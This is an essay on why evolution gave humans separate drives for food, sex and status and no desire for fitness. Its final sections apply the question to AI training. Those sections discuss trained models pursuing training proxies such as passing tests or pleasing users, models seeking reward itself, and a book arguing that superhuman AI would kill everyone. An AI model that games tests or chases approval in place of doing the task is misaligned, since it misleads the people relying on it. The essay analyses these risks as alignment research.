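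Mutations damage genes in every species, and selection removes the damage only where it reduces the number of offspring an animal leaves. Cats eat almost nothing but meat, which contains very little sugar, so a cat that can't taste sweetness loses little. A cat with no interest in mating would leave no kittens. The cat's broken sweet-receptor gene therefore suggests that selection maintains each drive separately, for as long as that drive helps the animal reproduce. The evidence is limited because it concerns a receptor on the tongue and not a motive in the brain. It also doesn't show whether the diet or the broken gene came first, and cats may have turned to an all-meat diet partly because they could no longer taste sugar.

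In humans the receptor still works, but sweetness is no longer a reliable sign of useful energy, because sugar is now cheap and people eat it well past the point where the extra energy helps them. Symons suggested that we may learn more about human appetite from the sugar, salt and fat in fast food than from the diet of hunter-gatherers. He also insisted that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is useful today.

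Calorie-free sweeteners such as saccharin, discovered in 1879, activate the sweet receptor but provide no usable energy. Many people choose diet drinks because they have no calories, which they wouldn't do if they wanted sweet things for the energy. This shows that people desire the taste itself, even when they know it brings no energy. It doesn't show that sweeteners reduce fitness, and they may well increase it for someone who already eats too much.

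### Sex

The sexual drive responds to features of other people and to the pleasure of sex. It doesn't respond to conception, which happens out of sight. For most of human history this made little difference, because someone who had more sex, or more partners, usually had more children. Satoshi Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, presents a formula by the anthropologist Daniel Pérusse for the number of conceptions a man could expect without contraception:

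potential conceptions = sum over partners of [ 1 − (1 − p)^P ]

*p* is the chance that one act of intercourse leads to conception, and *P* is the number of acts with a given partner. The term in brackets is the chance that this partner conceives at least once. If *p* is 3%, a hundred acts with one partner give an expected 0.95 conceptions, while ten acts with each of ten partners give 2.6. The formula applies only to a limited period, because a woman who is already pregnant can't conceive again, and it ignores whether the children survive. It still explains why a desire for sex, and for some men a desire for several partners, would have had much of the same effect as a desire for children.

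Contraception brings *p* close to zero without changing the desire. Symons wrote in 1990 that people in industrial societies typically reproduce far below their potential, and that most of them choose to. Family sizes have since fallen in most of the world. The global average was about five children per woman in the 1960s and is now about 2.3, just above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. Richer countries generally have smaller families, and in many of them the average is well below two.

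But contraceptive technology can only be part of the explanation. Birth rates in much of Europe fell steeply in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, decades before the contraceptive pill. Couples then relied largely on withdrawal, abstinence and late marriage. They had smaller families because they wanted them, and better methods later made that easier.

Behavioural ecologists can reply that having a small family may be a good way to have many descendants. von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, note that where children's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth, people who invest in status have reason to have fewer children. This makes sense for a farming family whose land can support only one heir. But it would explain why a modern couple has two children instead of four only if each of the two left at least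 twice as many descendants as each of the four would have. In rich countries almost every child survives to adulthood, even in large families, and children from small families mostly have small families themselves. Having fewer children does seem to give each child more education and money, but these advantages no longer produce nearly enough extra grandchildren to make up the difference.

### Status

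People pursue status in every society. Eric Alden Smith (2016), in *Status effects on men's reproductive success*, notes that attempts to gain or keep it are particularly evident among men. The drive responds to signs of deference and admiration. What earns these varies from place to place, and might be skill at hunting, a large herd or a seat on a council.

Researchers have directly measured the link between status and fitness. Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of men in 33 societies without modern industry, which they chose to limit the effects of contraception, modern medicine and a preference for small families. The measures of status included strength, hunting ability, wealth and political influence. The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31), which means status accounted for about 4% of the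 variation in men's reproductive success.

The effect depended on the measure of reproductive success and on whether men in the society could have several wives. The table gives the estimates, with signs set so that a positive number means higher-status men did better.

| Measure of success | Societies where some men had several wives | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
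| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success (such as number of wives or chance of marrying) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Children's survival | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's age, productivity and similar qualities | 0.00 | 0.15 |

High-status men's advantage came mainly from having more children, who were only slightly more likely to survive. The kind of status made almost no difference and, surprisingly, neither did the way people made their living. Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested the idea that status mattered little until farming allowed some men to accumulate wealth. They found an effect of 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among small-scale gardeners, 0.18 among farmers with ploughs, and 0.29 among herders. The differences between the groups were not significant, and only 15 results came from herders.

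The link is much weaker in humans than in other primates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi put the link between male rank and mating success in monkeys and apes at 0.80 on their scale. That corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66, which is still several times the human figure. But a weak link is enough for natural selection. As Symons pointed out, a correlation too small for researchers to detect can matter a great deal over evolutionary time. The data can't establish that the desire for status caused the extra children. Strong, healthy men may both rise in status and have more children, whether or not they care what others think of them. Modern foragers are also an imperfect guide to ancient ones, and the figures cover only men.

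In industrial societies, the link between status and number of children has weakened further. Kanazawa reports a correlation of −0.02 between income and number of children among about 12,000 American men surveyed between 1972 and 2000. This figure probably understates the link, because he adjusted for whether the men were currently married. He also found that men with higher incomes are more likely to marry, so the adjustment removes one of the main ways income could lead to children. Von Rueden and Jaeggi mention several studies in which wealthier men in industrial societies have modestly more children, largely because poorer men are more often childless.

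Pérusse's *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993) examined whether the older link between men's status and their number of children still held, using the formula for potential conceptions in a survey of French-speaking Quebec. As Kanazawa describes the results, men's status had a correlation of 0.00 with the number of children they had and 0.16 with the number they could have expected without contraception. Among unmarried men in their thirties, the second correlation was 0.63. This would fit the idea that status still brings men more sex, but that sex no longer leads to more children.

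The larger number deserves little weight. Pérusse recruited 433 people through acquaintances of students at two universities, and some of his subgroups had as few as eight members. In a group of 14 men, a measured correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.15 and 0.87. Kanazawa repeated the analysis with nationally representative American surveys and found a similar but much weaker pattern. Unmarried men whose income was one standard deviation higher had 0.09 standard deviations more sexual partners over five years, and 0.05 more over one year. Unmarried women's income made no difference to their number of partners.

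Kanazawa concludes that wealthy men would have more children if it weren't for contraception. That goes beyond his data, since people might choose partners differently if every encounter could lead to a child. Even if he is wrong, people who have decided to have no more children, or none at all, still care about promotions and reputation, and few would see the decision as a reason to stop.

### Whether evolution failed

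AI researchers draw lessons from this history about whether a system will pursue what its training process selects for, but they disagree about whether it shows a failure. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that humans don't maximise fitness and regularly trade it away for other things. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does the same job better, by calculating where food and safety are likely to be. Most people would refuse, even if the operation had no effect on their attractiveness to mates. He then imagines offering to kill the reader and use the same atoms to build something that spreads the reader's genes as effectively as possible, an offer that a fitness-maximiser would accept at once.

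Sperm donation makes the same point as these thought experiments, but it is a real opportunity. The blogger Dynomight observes in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible today should give up friends, money and romance and donate sperm to as many people as he could. One Dutch donor may have a thousand biological children. Hardly anyone finds this attractive, because no human drive responds to it, and understanding the arithmetic is not enough to tempt men.

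Jacob Cannell thinks this kind of evidence misses the point. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023), he argues that we should judge evolution by its results, which he considers spectacular. If a typical great ape species scores 1 for population, humans score more than 10,000. He calls it a mistake to complain about condoms when the species has done so well, and suspects that a mind that aimed only at fitness would have been a poor design. He adds that we haven't found the ruins of other intelligent species that stopped having children, as we might expect if a mismatch between intelligence and reproduction were usually disastrous.

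The last of these points is weak because, as far as anyone knows, humans are the only species to have developed advanced technology, and we can't tell from one case how often the transition goes wrong. A more basic objection to the main argument appeared in the discussion below the post. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not they increase the population. Suppose that carriers of a gene always have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but each percentage point of the population that carries it lowers everyone's offspring by 0.2%. The gene spreads until everyone has it, at which point everyone has 16% fewer offspring than before it appeared (1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84).

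Another commenter objected that relative frequency gives absurd results as a measure of success, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would score perfectly if all ten survivors carried it. This is a reasonable objection to calling such a gene a success, but it doesn't change how selection works. Cannell replied that the exact measure hardly matters, because humans have done well by any reasonable one. His argument does show that separate drives, combined with intelligence, did not ruin the species and went with enormous growth. This counts against the fear that a gap between what a process selects for and what its products want must always end in catastrophe. However, the growth owes a great deal to farming and medicine, which people developed because they disliked hunger and the death of their children. Cannell himself writes that evolution didn't make fitness the only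 goal in human minds, although he thinks some people consciously pursue something like it, and he suggests the old nobility's preoccupation with bloodlines as an example.

Kaj Sotala questions whether fitness was ever the target of evolution. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour, starting with 100 moths in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light version. All the moths with two light copies breed, as do three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, each original light copy leaves 45 on average and each dark copy 32.5, so the light version rises to 67.5%. Fitness here measures how strongly the breeder favours light moths. The breeder is selecting for lightness, and it would be odd to say the moths were bred for fitness and happened to become light.

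In Sotala's view, the calculation is the same when birds do the selecting, but the favoured trait can change. In England, factory soot made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see than light ones, and cleaner air later reversed the advantage. So evolution selected people for many traits at different times, such as sexual jealousy and care for their young, and people still act on them.

One reply is that the moth breeder chose a colour first and then bred the moths that had it, whereas in the wild a colour becomes common because it helps moths survive and reproduce where they live. The favoured colour changes when the trees change, but the reason it is favoured doesn't. Survival and reproduction therefore describe what selection consistently favours better than any one trait does. Sotala is still right that selection acted only on traits that affected people's fitness, not on whether they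 wanted fitness.

His second argument, that people have kept the desires selection gave them, has more evidence behind it. He points out that people have long limited how many children they have. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children, and fieldworkers among the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, while farmers can put children to work and generally have more of them. Sotala infers that people always weighed children against other things and that the balance shifts with circumstances. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children, so 78% had or wanted them.

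Dynomight reaches a similar view by scoring, out of ten, how strongly modern people still pursue seven evolved goals. Status gets 10, finding a mate 8 and parenting 7, and the average of all seven is 8.2. Dynomight admits the scores are guesses, but most readers would probably agree that the desires themselves remain strong.

Sotala accepts that a drive, once it exists, keeps operating even when its effects change, and that it may then no longer promote fitness. He rejects the stronger claim that people's behaviour has become unrecognisable by the standards of their ancestors. He seems right about this, since a forager from 20,000 years ago would understand the wish for a good meal, a lover or a respected name. But family sizes in rich countries have fallen a lot while the drives stayed much the same, and family size is the one quantity that selection consistently rewarded.

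Soares agrees that people care about children but asks whether they care about the genes. He suggests that parents would love their child no less if the child could somehow live on without a genome. Adoption supports his view. People who adopt an unrelated child spend years and a great deal of money on someone who will pass on none of their genes, and few of them feel that the child is a substitute for what they really wanted.

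## Why the drives never merged into a desire for fitness

People with a single desire for fitness would have adjusted to every change in diet, climate and customs. They would have wanted sugar when short of energy and lost interest in it once well fed. Researchers have suggested at least five reasons why people have many drives instead. These reasons are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about when a single motive would replace the drives.

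### Fitness is hard to perceive and slow to arrive

People taste sugar as soon as they eat it, but any birth that follows sex comes about nine months later. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006), an economics paper on where desires come from, puts the chance of a successful birth from a random sexual encounter at about 2%. Fitness takes even longer to observe, since it depends on whether the children have children.

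Births are visible, but a person sees too few of them to learn much. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with two ways of life, A and B. A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while B produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. Suppose an individual tries each once, keeps whichever produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. The individual settles on A only two-thirds of the time. Ten trials of each would raise this to about 94%, but few people have enough children for twenty trials.

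An individual born with a preference for A always chooses it and has 5/3 offspring on average. The experimenter averages 14/9, not counting offspring from the trials, because it chooses B a third of the time. The difference is about 7% per generation, so the ratio of individuals with the inborn preference to experimenters doubles every ten generations. The preference reflects the experience of many ancestors, which no individual could gather in one lifetime.

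If this is the main cause, drives should attach to things that the senses detect quickly and often, including cues for advantages that nobody can see. Sweetness and sexual pleasure fit this pattern. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, mention the less obvious example of potential mates with compatible immune systems, who appear to smell good. The smell may steer people towards healthier children.

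However, people also want things they will never perceive, such as a good name after death. And slow feedback explains only why people don't learn to desire fitness, not why they aren't born with that desire. Selection could in principle have built in a desire for descendants, just as it built in a liking for sugar.

### Ancestors had no concept of fitness

One reason may be that our ancestors had no concept of fitness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton did not publish the mathematics of inclusive fitness until 1964. Selection can strengthen a desire only if some individuals already have it, and nobody could plan to maximise a quantity that nobody had thought of. This is the must-exist-first objection applied to human motives. It implies that people should strongly want the nearest thing to fitness that their ancestors could think about.

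Critics in online discussions of AI have used this implication to argue against the explanation. Ancestors could recognise and count their grandchildren, and the number of surviving grandchildren is a much better guide to fitness than sweetness or status. Someone who wanted only grandchildren would treat food, sex and friends as means to that end and drop each one when it stopped helping. Yet most people who like the thought of two grandchildren don't find the thought of 100 grandchildren fifty times as appealing. On an ordinary day, comfort, curiosity and ambition influence them far more than the desire for grandchildren does.

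People do want grandchildren to some degree, and many grandparents work hard to raise them. If that wish already existed, a missing concept can't explain why it remained one drive among many.

A desire for fitness could have taken over only if people made plans based on it, those plans produced more descendants than the ordinary drives did, and genes affected the strength of the desire. The critics' case is weakest on the second requirement. An eighteen-year-old who chooses friends and meals for the sake of grandchildren forty years later needs to know how those choices affect grandchildren, while one with ordinary drives eats well and makes friends without knowing this. Nobody has compared the two kinds of people, but computer scientists have made a similar comparison with simulated animals.

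### Agents that get more fitness by wanting something else

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed an idea from an earlier paper, Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They separated an agent's reward from its fitness, which the experimenters calculate from its whole life. They then looked for the reward that leads to the highest fitness:

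best reward = the r that maximises the average, over environments, of [ fitness of a life spent learning from r ]

The candidate rewards include one given directly for fitness, so the best candidate does at least as well as that one, and the question is whether any other does better.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms on a three-by-three grid. Each row was a dead-end corridor, with a worm at the end of one of them. The bird could detect the worm only when standing on the same square. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 time steps.

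The bird built a model of its world from experience and always chose the best action according to that model. But the model included only what the bird could observe at that moment, so it had no record of which corridors the bird had recently searched. Singh and colleagues combined two kinds of reward. One rewarded eating, and the other rewarded doing something in a place where the bird had not done it recently. They searched for the best weights for the two rewards and averaged the results over 200 runs.

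| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that was rewarded only for eating usually ate one worm and then got stuck. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, but the next worm was always somewhere else. A bird that moved at random did better because it kept moving. The best reward weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, which made the bird search the corridors systematically for its whole life.

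The other experiment used a larger grid with two boxes in fixed corners. A closed box always contained food, but the agent had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box closed again after ten steps on average. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, and the best one rewarded eating and, by a smaller amount, opening a box. Agents with this reward function learned to run back and forth between the boxes. Agents with the best reward function based only on eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed.

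In a second version, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward still made opening a box less unpleasant than other hungry states, so the agent played with the empty boxes and knew how to use them when food appeared. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take enough time to eat.

A smaller example shows why such a reward can help. Suppose a forager lives for ten days and can either pick berries, which provide 2 units of food a day, or crack nuts, which provide nothing for three days while it learns and then 5 units a day. A forager that wants only food tries nuts on the first day, gets nothing, and picks berries from then on, eating 18 units in total. A forager that also enjoys cracking nuts as much as 3 units of food a day keeps cracking and eats 35. But if the nuts never open in half of the places where foragers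 live, the second forager averages only 17.5 units, slightly less than the first. A forager that knew from the start whether and when the nuts would open could choose correctly without enjoying the cracking.

If this explanation is right, extra rewards should help less as agents live longer and understand more. Singh and colleagues likewise say that an agent with enough time, a stable environment and a suitable way of representing it could reach the highest fitness with a simple reward for fitness. In their view, one of the main functions of the extra rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations.

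The experimenters chose those limitations, and a bird that remembered which corridors it had searched would have done much better with a reward only for eating. Real animals have limitations too, but nobody knows whether theirs matter as much. The best rewards in both experiments still included one for eating, which was fitness in these simulations. So the results explain why people have drives besides a desire for fitness, but not why they lack that desire.

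### What an individual doesn't know

The economic models, which focus on what an animal knows when it makes a choice, lead to a similar conclusion. Samuelson and Swinkels consider a single decision, such as whether to eat some food that is risky to get. The animal survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't, but it may estimate these probabilities badly. Its utility, the quantity its choices maximise, is 1 for surviving to reproduce, plus y for eating. It eats if its estimate of p − q, plus y, is greater than zero.

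They prove that the best y is zero only if the animal's estimates are right on average when it thinks the two options are equally good. Otherwise, a liking or dislike for the act itself can correct the error. In one example, the animal perceives p exactly, and p is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of q is a random number between 0 and 1. When the animal thinks the options are equal, p is 1/2 on average, so eating is better by 1/6. The best y is 1/3. The table gives the resulting chances of survival.

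| What the animal wants | When it eats | Chance of surviving to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | p exceeds its impression of q | 50.0% |
| Survival, plus a liking for eating worth 1/3 | p + 1/3 exceeds its impression of q | 52.5% |
| Eating only | always | 50.0% |
| Survival only, with accurate knowledge of q | p exceeds 1/3 | 55.6% |

A liking for food helps an animal that doesn't understand its world. Samuelson and Swinkels say that an agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would do strictly better if its only goal were to have as many descendants as possible than if it also valued eating and sex. They think selection can't easily supply this understanding. A mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, but building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health would take a huge number of coordinated changes.

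Their account predicts that a drive will be strong where an individual's own judgement is unreliable, not simply where the activity matters most. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate desire for courtship. Fear works similarly. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp is fatal once in a thousand times and otherwise uneventful, while eating a poisonous mushroom is fatal twice in a thousand times and otherwise causes illness. Eating one mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but the person who eats it usually falls ill and learns to stop. The person who crosses the swamp gets no such warning, and over a thousand crossings has a 63% chance of dying. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why many people fear snakes even when told that a particular snake is harmless, while few people fear mushrooms.

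They also argue that the strength of a desire should vary with the situation. A hunter may know much about the dangers of a particular hunt but little about the chance of famine next year. It could therefore help to desire meat moderately when it is far away and much more strongly when it is within reach. This would explain why people find it easier to resist nuts in the cupboard than nuts on the table. These predictions match familiar experience, but the paper contains no data, and other theories also predict that people find nearby food hard to resist.

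The table also shows a weakness in the argument. An animal that wants only to eat does no better than one that wants only to survive, and the best ignorant animal wants both. So the model seems to predict that people would want descendants and also like food, rather than have a set of drives and no desire for fitness.

Rayo and Robson partly answer this. They ask, "Why did evolution not give us a utility function that is offspring alone?" In their model, genes carry what selection has established over many generations, such as the value of fatty food, while the individual has local information, such as where the prey is today. They show that, under certain assumptions, the individual makes the best possible choice if its utility is the number of its offspring (adjusted for their quality) plus a term that depends on its actions and the inherited information. They also point out that, because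 offspring result from actions and circumstances, a utility that contains only actions and circumstances can produce the same choices. An animal with the right drives could therefore choose just as well without any desire for offspring.

This shows that a separate desire for offspring is unnecessary in the model, but not that selection would leave it out. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, had already argued that a utility based on expected offspring lets an individual adapt rapidly to circumstances it has never met. The philosopher Jack Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objected that Robson's scenarios ignore other work on evolution that gives a somewhat different picture of behaviour. The objection is reasonable for all these models, since they treat a mind as one flexible maximiser and are used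 only to work out what it should maximise.

Another economic argument is that selection sometimes works against individuals who try to have as many offspring as possible. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a population of identical agents who all choose between the same two actions. One action succeeds in 80% of generations and the other in the remaining 20%, and only agents that chose the successful action reproduce. Each agent has the best chance of reproducing if it always picks the more reliable action. But if they all do this, the population dies out the first time that action fails, and its chance of lasting twenty generations is about 1%. A population that splits 80 to 20 between the two actions grows fastest in the long run, although its members then succeed only 68% of the time on average.

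Brennan and colleagues note that the exact split depends on every copy facing the same risk and on failures leaving no offspring. Milder versions could apply to droughts and epidemics, which affect whole populations. This is an argument against a desire for one's own expected offspring but not against every desire for fitness, because someone who cared about the long-run success of the family line would accept the split.

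### Too few generations since contraception

Perhaps the drives have not merged because they stopped matching fitness only recently. Modern contraception has been widely available for only two or three generations, and the earlier fall in European family sizes began only a few generations before that. If so, people who want children most should now be leaving the most descendants, and the desire for children should be spreading.

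Some evidence suggests that it could. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, combined United Nations population forecasts with the fact that children of large families tend to have larger families themselves. Children from large families also make up a disproportionate share of the next generation. The breeder's equation, a standard formula of the kind used in the calculation of the steps to an eye, gives the size of the effect:

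change in one generation = heritability × (average family size of the children's parents − average family size of all adults)

Suppose ten couples have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 children. The average couple has 1.8 children, but the average child grows up in a family with 2.67, because large families contain more children. If the heritability of family size is 0.3, the next generation will have 0.3 × (2.67 − 1.8) = 0.26 more children per couple, for an average of about 2.06. Collins and Page used a heritability of 0.3 and 30-year generations, according to *How Long Will Population Fall?* on the blog Overcoming Bias. In their projection, world fertility begins to rise around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without heritability.

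The Institute for Family Studies points out in *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* that the forecast depends on strong assumptions, including that nothing else continues to push family sizes down. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, one of the two researchers described heritability as a force acting against the decline and said more research is needed on whether fertility will recover to replacement level.

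*Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* gives two reasons for doubting that the population will recover. Family sizes are falling even in groups that have many children, and children don't reliably copy their parents. For example, women with three children have about 1.5 daughters each. If only 60% of those daughters also have three children, each woman has 0.9 daughters who do the same, and the group shrinks unless others join it. But even in a shrinking population, selection can still favour people who want children, as long as they leave more descendants than everyone else.

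However, a stronger desire for children would be a stronger version of an existing drive, not a desire for fitness, and an adopted child could still satisfy it. Traits that have little to do with wanting children, such as religious commitment or carelessness with contraception, may also make family size heritable, and selection would favour them as well.

Contraception is too recent to explain why the drives stayed separate over the roughly 300,000 years, or about 10,000 generations, that modern humans lived before it. Selection strengthened and weakened many traits in that time. The drives probably stayed separate because they worked well enough together that a single motive would have offered little advantage.

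### One scale without a single goal

An animal with separate drives needs some way to choose between them. A hungry animal that sees a potential mate can't eat and court at once. Neuroscientists have found signs that the human brain makes such choices by comparing different kinds of reward on one scale, sometimes called a common currency. In *The root of all value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined data from thirteen brain-imaging studies and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, reflected how much people valued quite different rewards. Robson and Robalino similarly treat utility as measurable brain activity that drives choices, and not just as an economist's way of describing them.

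Philosophers have debated how such a scale might have evolved. Kim Sterelny contrasts researchers who see humans as maximising fitness with those who see them as maximising utility. In his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*, he distinguished drives, which respond to bodily signals such as thirst, from preferences, which rank possible states of the world. He thought bodily signals about an animal's own needs were generally reliable, so the pressures that led animals to form complex beliefs about their surroundings would not apply in the same way to their motives.

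David Spurrett disagreed in *The Descent of Preferences*. He argued that an animal with many possible actions, each with different benefits and drawbacks, gains by representing how valuable each one is. Selection could therefore turn drives into preferences, which use the animal's time and energy more efficiently. Spurrett added that no animal represents values completely or consistently, since doing so has drawbacks of its own. On his account, the benefit comes from comparing options, which an animal can do without knowing what the values ultimately measure.

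Suppose someone's brain rates a meal at 4, work at 5 and sex at 7, so the person chooses sex. After a day without food, the meal's rating rises to 9 and the person eats. The brain makes one decision each time, but the ratings come from separate sources. If they all came from an estimate of fitness, contraception would sharply lower the rating of sex, which it usually doesn't.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that the drives are more unified than this. He compares them to vision, in which the brain uses light as evidence about how far away an object is. He suggests that the pleasure of sugar is likewise evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that every motive aims to track it. This would explain why someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

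If he is right, the drives did merge in one sense, because they all provide evidence about the same thing, basic value. But basic value is not fitness. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in directing behaviour, and says that a person could organise their life around holiness even if nothing in the world were holy. His theory also requires the signals to be reasonably accurate. If basic value were healthy eating and the signal were sugar, a learning system of this kind would never settle on the right estimates.

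Selection doesn't require the animal to have a single goal either. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that one simple criterion, surviving long enough to reproduce, produced animals that seem designed for many things, such as flying, seeing and hearing.

### When separate proxies persist

No single explanation accounts for the whole pattern. Poor feedback and limited knowledge explain why drives are useful, and the close match between drives and reproduction in the past explains why selection had little reason to replace them. Taken together, the explanations suggest that separate proxies are most likely to persist under these conditions:

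- **Poor feedback.** The effects on the selected quantity come too late, or too rarely, for an individual to learn from them.
- **No usable concept.** The individual can't represent the selected quantity, or can represent it but doesn't use it in planning.
- **Limited knowledge.** The individual can't predict which actions will increase the quantity, so pursuing it directly brings less of it than following the proxies does.
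- **Close agreement.** The proxies nearly always go along with the selected quantity during selection, so a single motive would gain little.
- **A way to settle conflicts.** The individual can compare the proxies and choose between them without referring to the selected quantity.
- **Little selection after they diverge.** Once the proxies stop matching the selected quantity, selection has had little time to act, or it can improve results more easily by strengthening one proxy than by creating a new motive.

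## Which part of AI training evolution should be compared with

Before we can apply these conditions to AI, we have to decide which part of AI training corresponds to natural selection and which to a human lifetime. Researchers disagree about this, and the answer changes what we would predict from the human case.

Turner's counterexample pairs natural selection with gradient descent, and a human being with a trained model. Call this the evolution mapping.

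Quintin Pope and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes prefer a lifetime mapping, in which gradient descent corresponds to a person's learning and natural selection corresponds to the engineers who choose a network's architecture and reward. Selection changes only the genome, which determines how a brain learns and which experiences it finds rewarding, and a person learns the rest during their life.

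| In humans | In AI, on the evolution mapping | In AI, on the lifetime mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers choosing the architecture and reward |
| Genome | Weights | Training code |
| Learning during life | What the model works out within one task | Gradient descent |
| Fitness | Reward | The engineers' own aims |
| Pleasure and other reward signals in the brain | Drives that formed in training | Reward |

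### Arguments for each mapping

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes divides the analogy into three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason about as broadly as people can. An automated search will find the AI's algorithm, the search will do most of the design work, and the finished algorithm will be able to think without the search still running. Human brains meet the last condition, since a person can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes expects at least one of the three claims to be false of AGI.

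One of his reasons is that people have written the successful learning algorithms themselves and used automated search only to adjust some of the settings. Automated search is good at producing algorithms that are complicated but quick to run. An image classifier, for example, has to encode what trucks look like from every angle, but it can label thousands of pictures a second. A learning algorithm rests on a few general principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so a search that had to run it millions of times would be far too slow.

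Another reason is that people learn while they think. What someone works out in the first five minutes on a problem changes their brain for the next five, whereas a language model's weights stay the same while it answers. Byrnes wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and he doubted that such a system would be enough by itself. Models with fixed weights can now carry out long tasks by writing down their reasoning and reading it back, so this part of his argument is weaker than it was.

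The machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman starts from the same feature but reaches the opposite conclusion in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He notes that neural networks, unlike people, have separate phases of training and use, and that a language model trains on far more text than a person could ever read.

AI training resembles both a person's learning and evolution. Gradient descent changes the network that produces the behaviour, as a person's learning does. But it usually stops before anyone uses the model, and the amount of data is closer to the experience of a population than of a person. Byrnes's argument is about how developers will build AGI, not what it will want. He says he has no idea whether the route he expects would make safe AI easier or harder to build.

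### How each mapping changes the prediction

If AI training is compared with evolution, reward corresponds to fitness. People don't organise their lives around fitness, so by analogy a model would pursue things that correlated with reward in training, such as passing tests or pleasing users, and would have little interest in reward itself.

On the lifetime mapping, reward corresponds to the brain's reward signals, so the question is whether people pursue those signals for their own sake. Pope thinks they mostly don't. He expects that most people would refuse to press a button that produced the greatest possible reward in their brain but killed a beloved relative. He also notes that the brain constantly adjusts to predict what the eyes will see, but nobody sits in a dark room to make those predictions perfect. Turner's pizza example belongs to this mapping too, because its reward is a signal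 in the brain.

But people do pursue pleasure to some extent. They choose diet drinks for the taste, and some return to drugs they have strong reasons to avoid. The lifetime mapping therefore predicts a learner that cares mostly about the things that led to reward and partly about reward itself. It allows for more reward-seeking than the evolution mapping does, since hardly anyone pursues fitness even as a minor goal.

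Pope once roughly estimated that, when we predict an AI's values, about 60% of the weight should go to evidence from human learning, 4% to human evolution and 36% to everything else, including machine learning experiments. One reason he gave human learning more weight than evolution was that billions of people have each formed their own values, while the human species evolved only once. He later moved much of the weight to the machine learning experiments.

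He also thinks the lifetime mapping makes people's liking for ice cream unsurprising. Selection produced brains that treat sugar and fat as rewarding, so eating ice cream makes a person more inclined to eat it again. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he grants that this is hard when the reward comes from another trained model that nobody fully understands.

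This advice is sound but doesn't settle the question of reward-seeking. A developer could reward only good behaviour and still not know whether the model was trying to do the task or to get a good score.

The lesson of the eye depends less on the choice of mapping. On the lifetime mapping, the evolution of eyes corresponds to a series of engineering decisions, so by itself it provides little evidence about gradient descent. But the staircase experiment tested gradient descent directly and supports the same lesson. The claim that separate drives persist has much less support from direct tests, so it depends more on the comparison with humans.

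### The 2025 book and its critics

The best-known recent comparison between evolution and AI training is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares. The book argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Its chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses human evolution to argue that developers can't predict what a trained AI will want.

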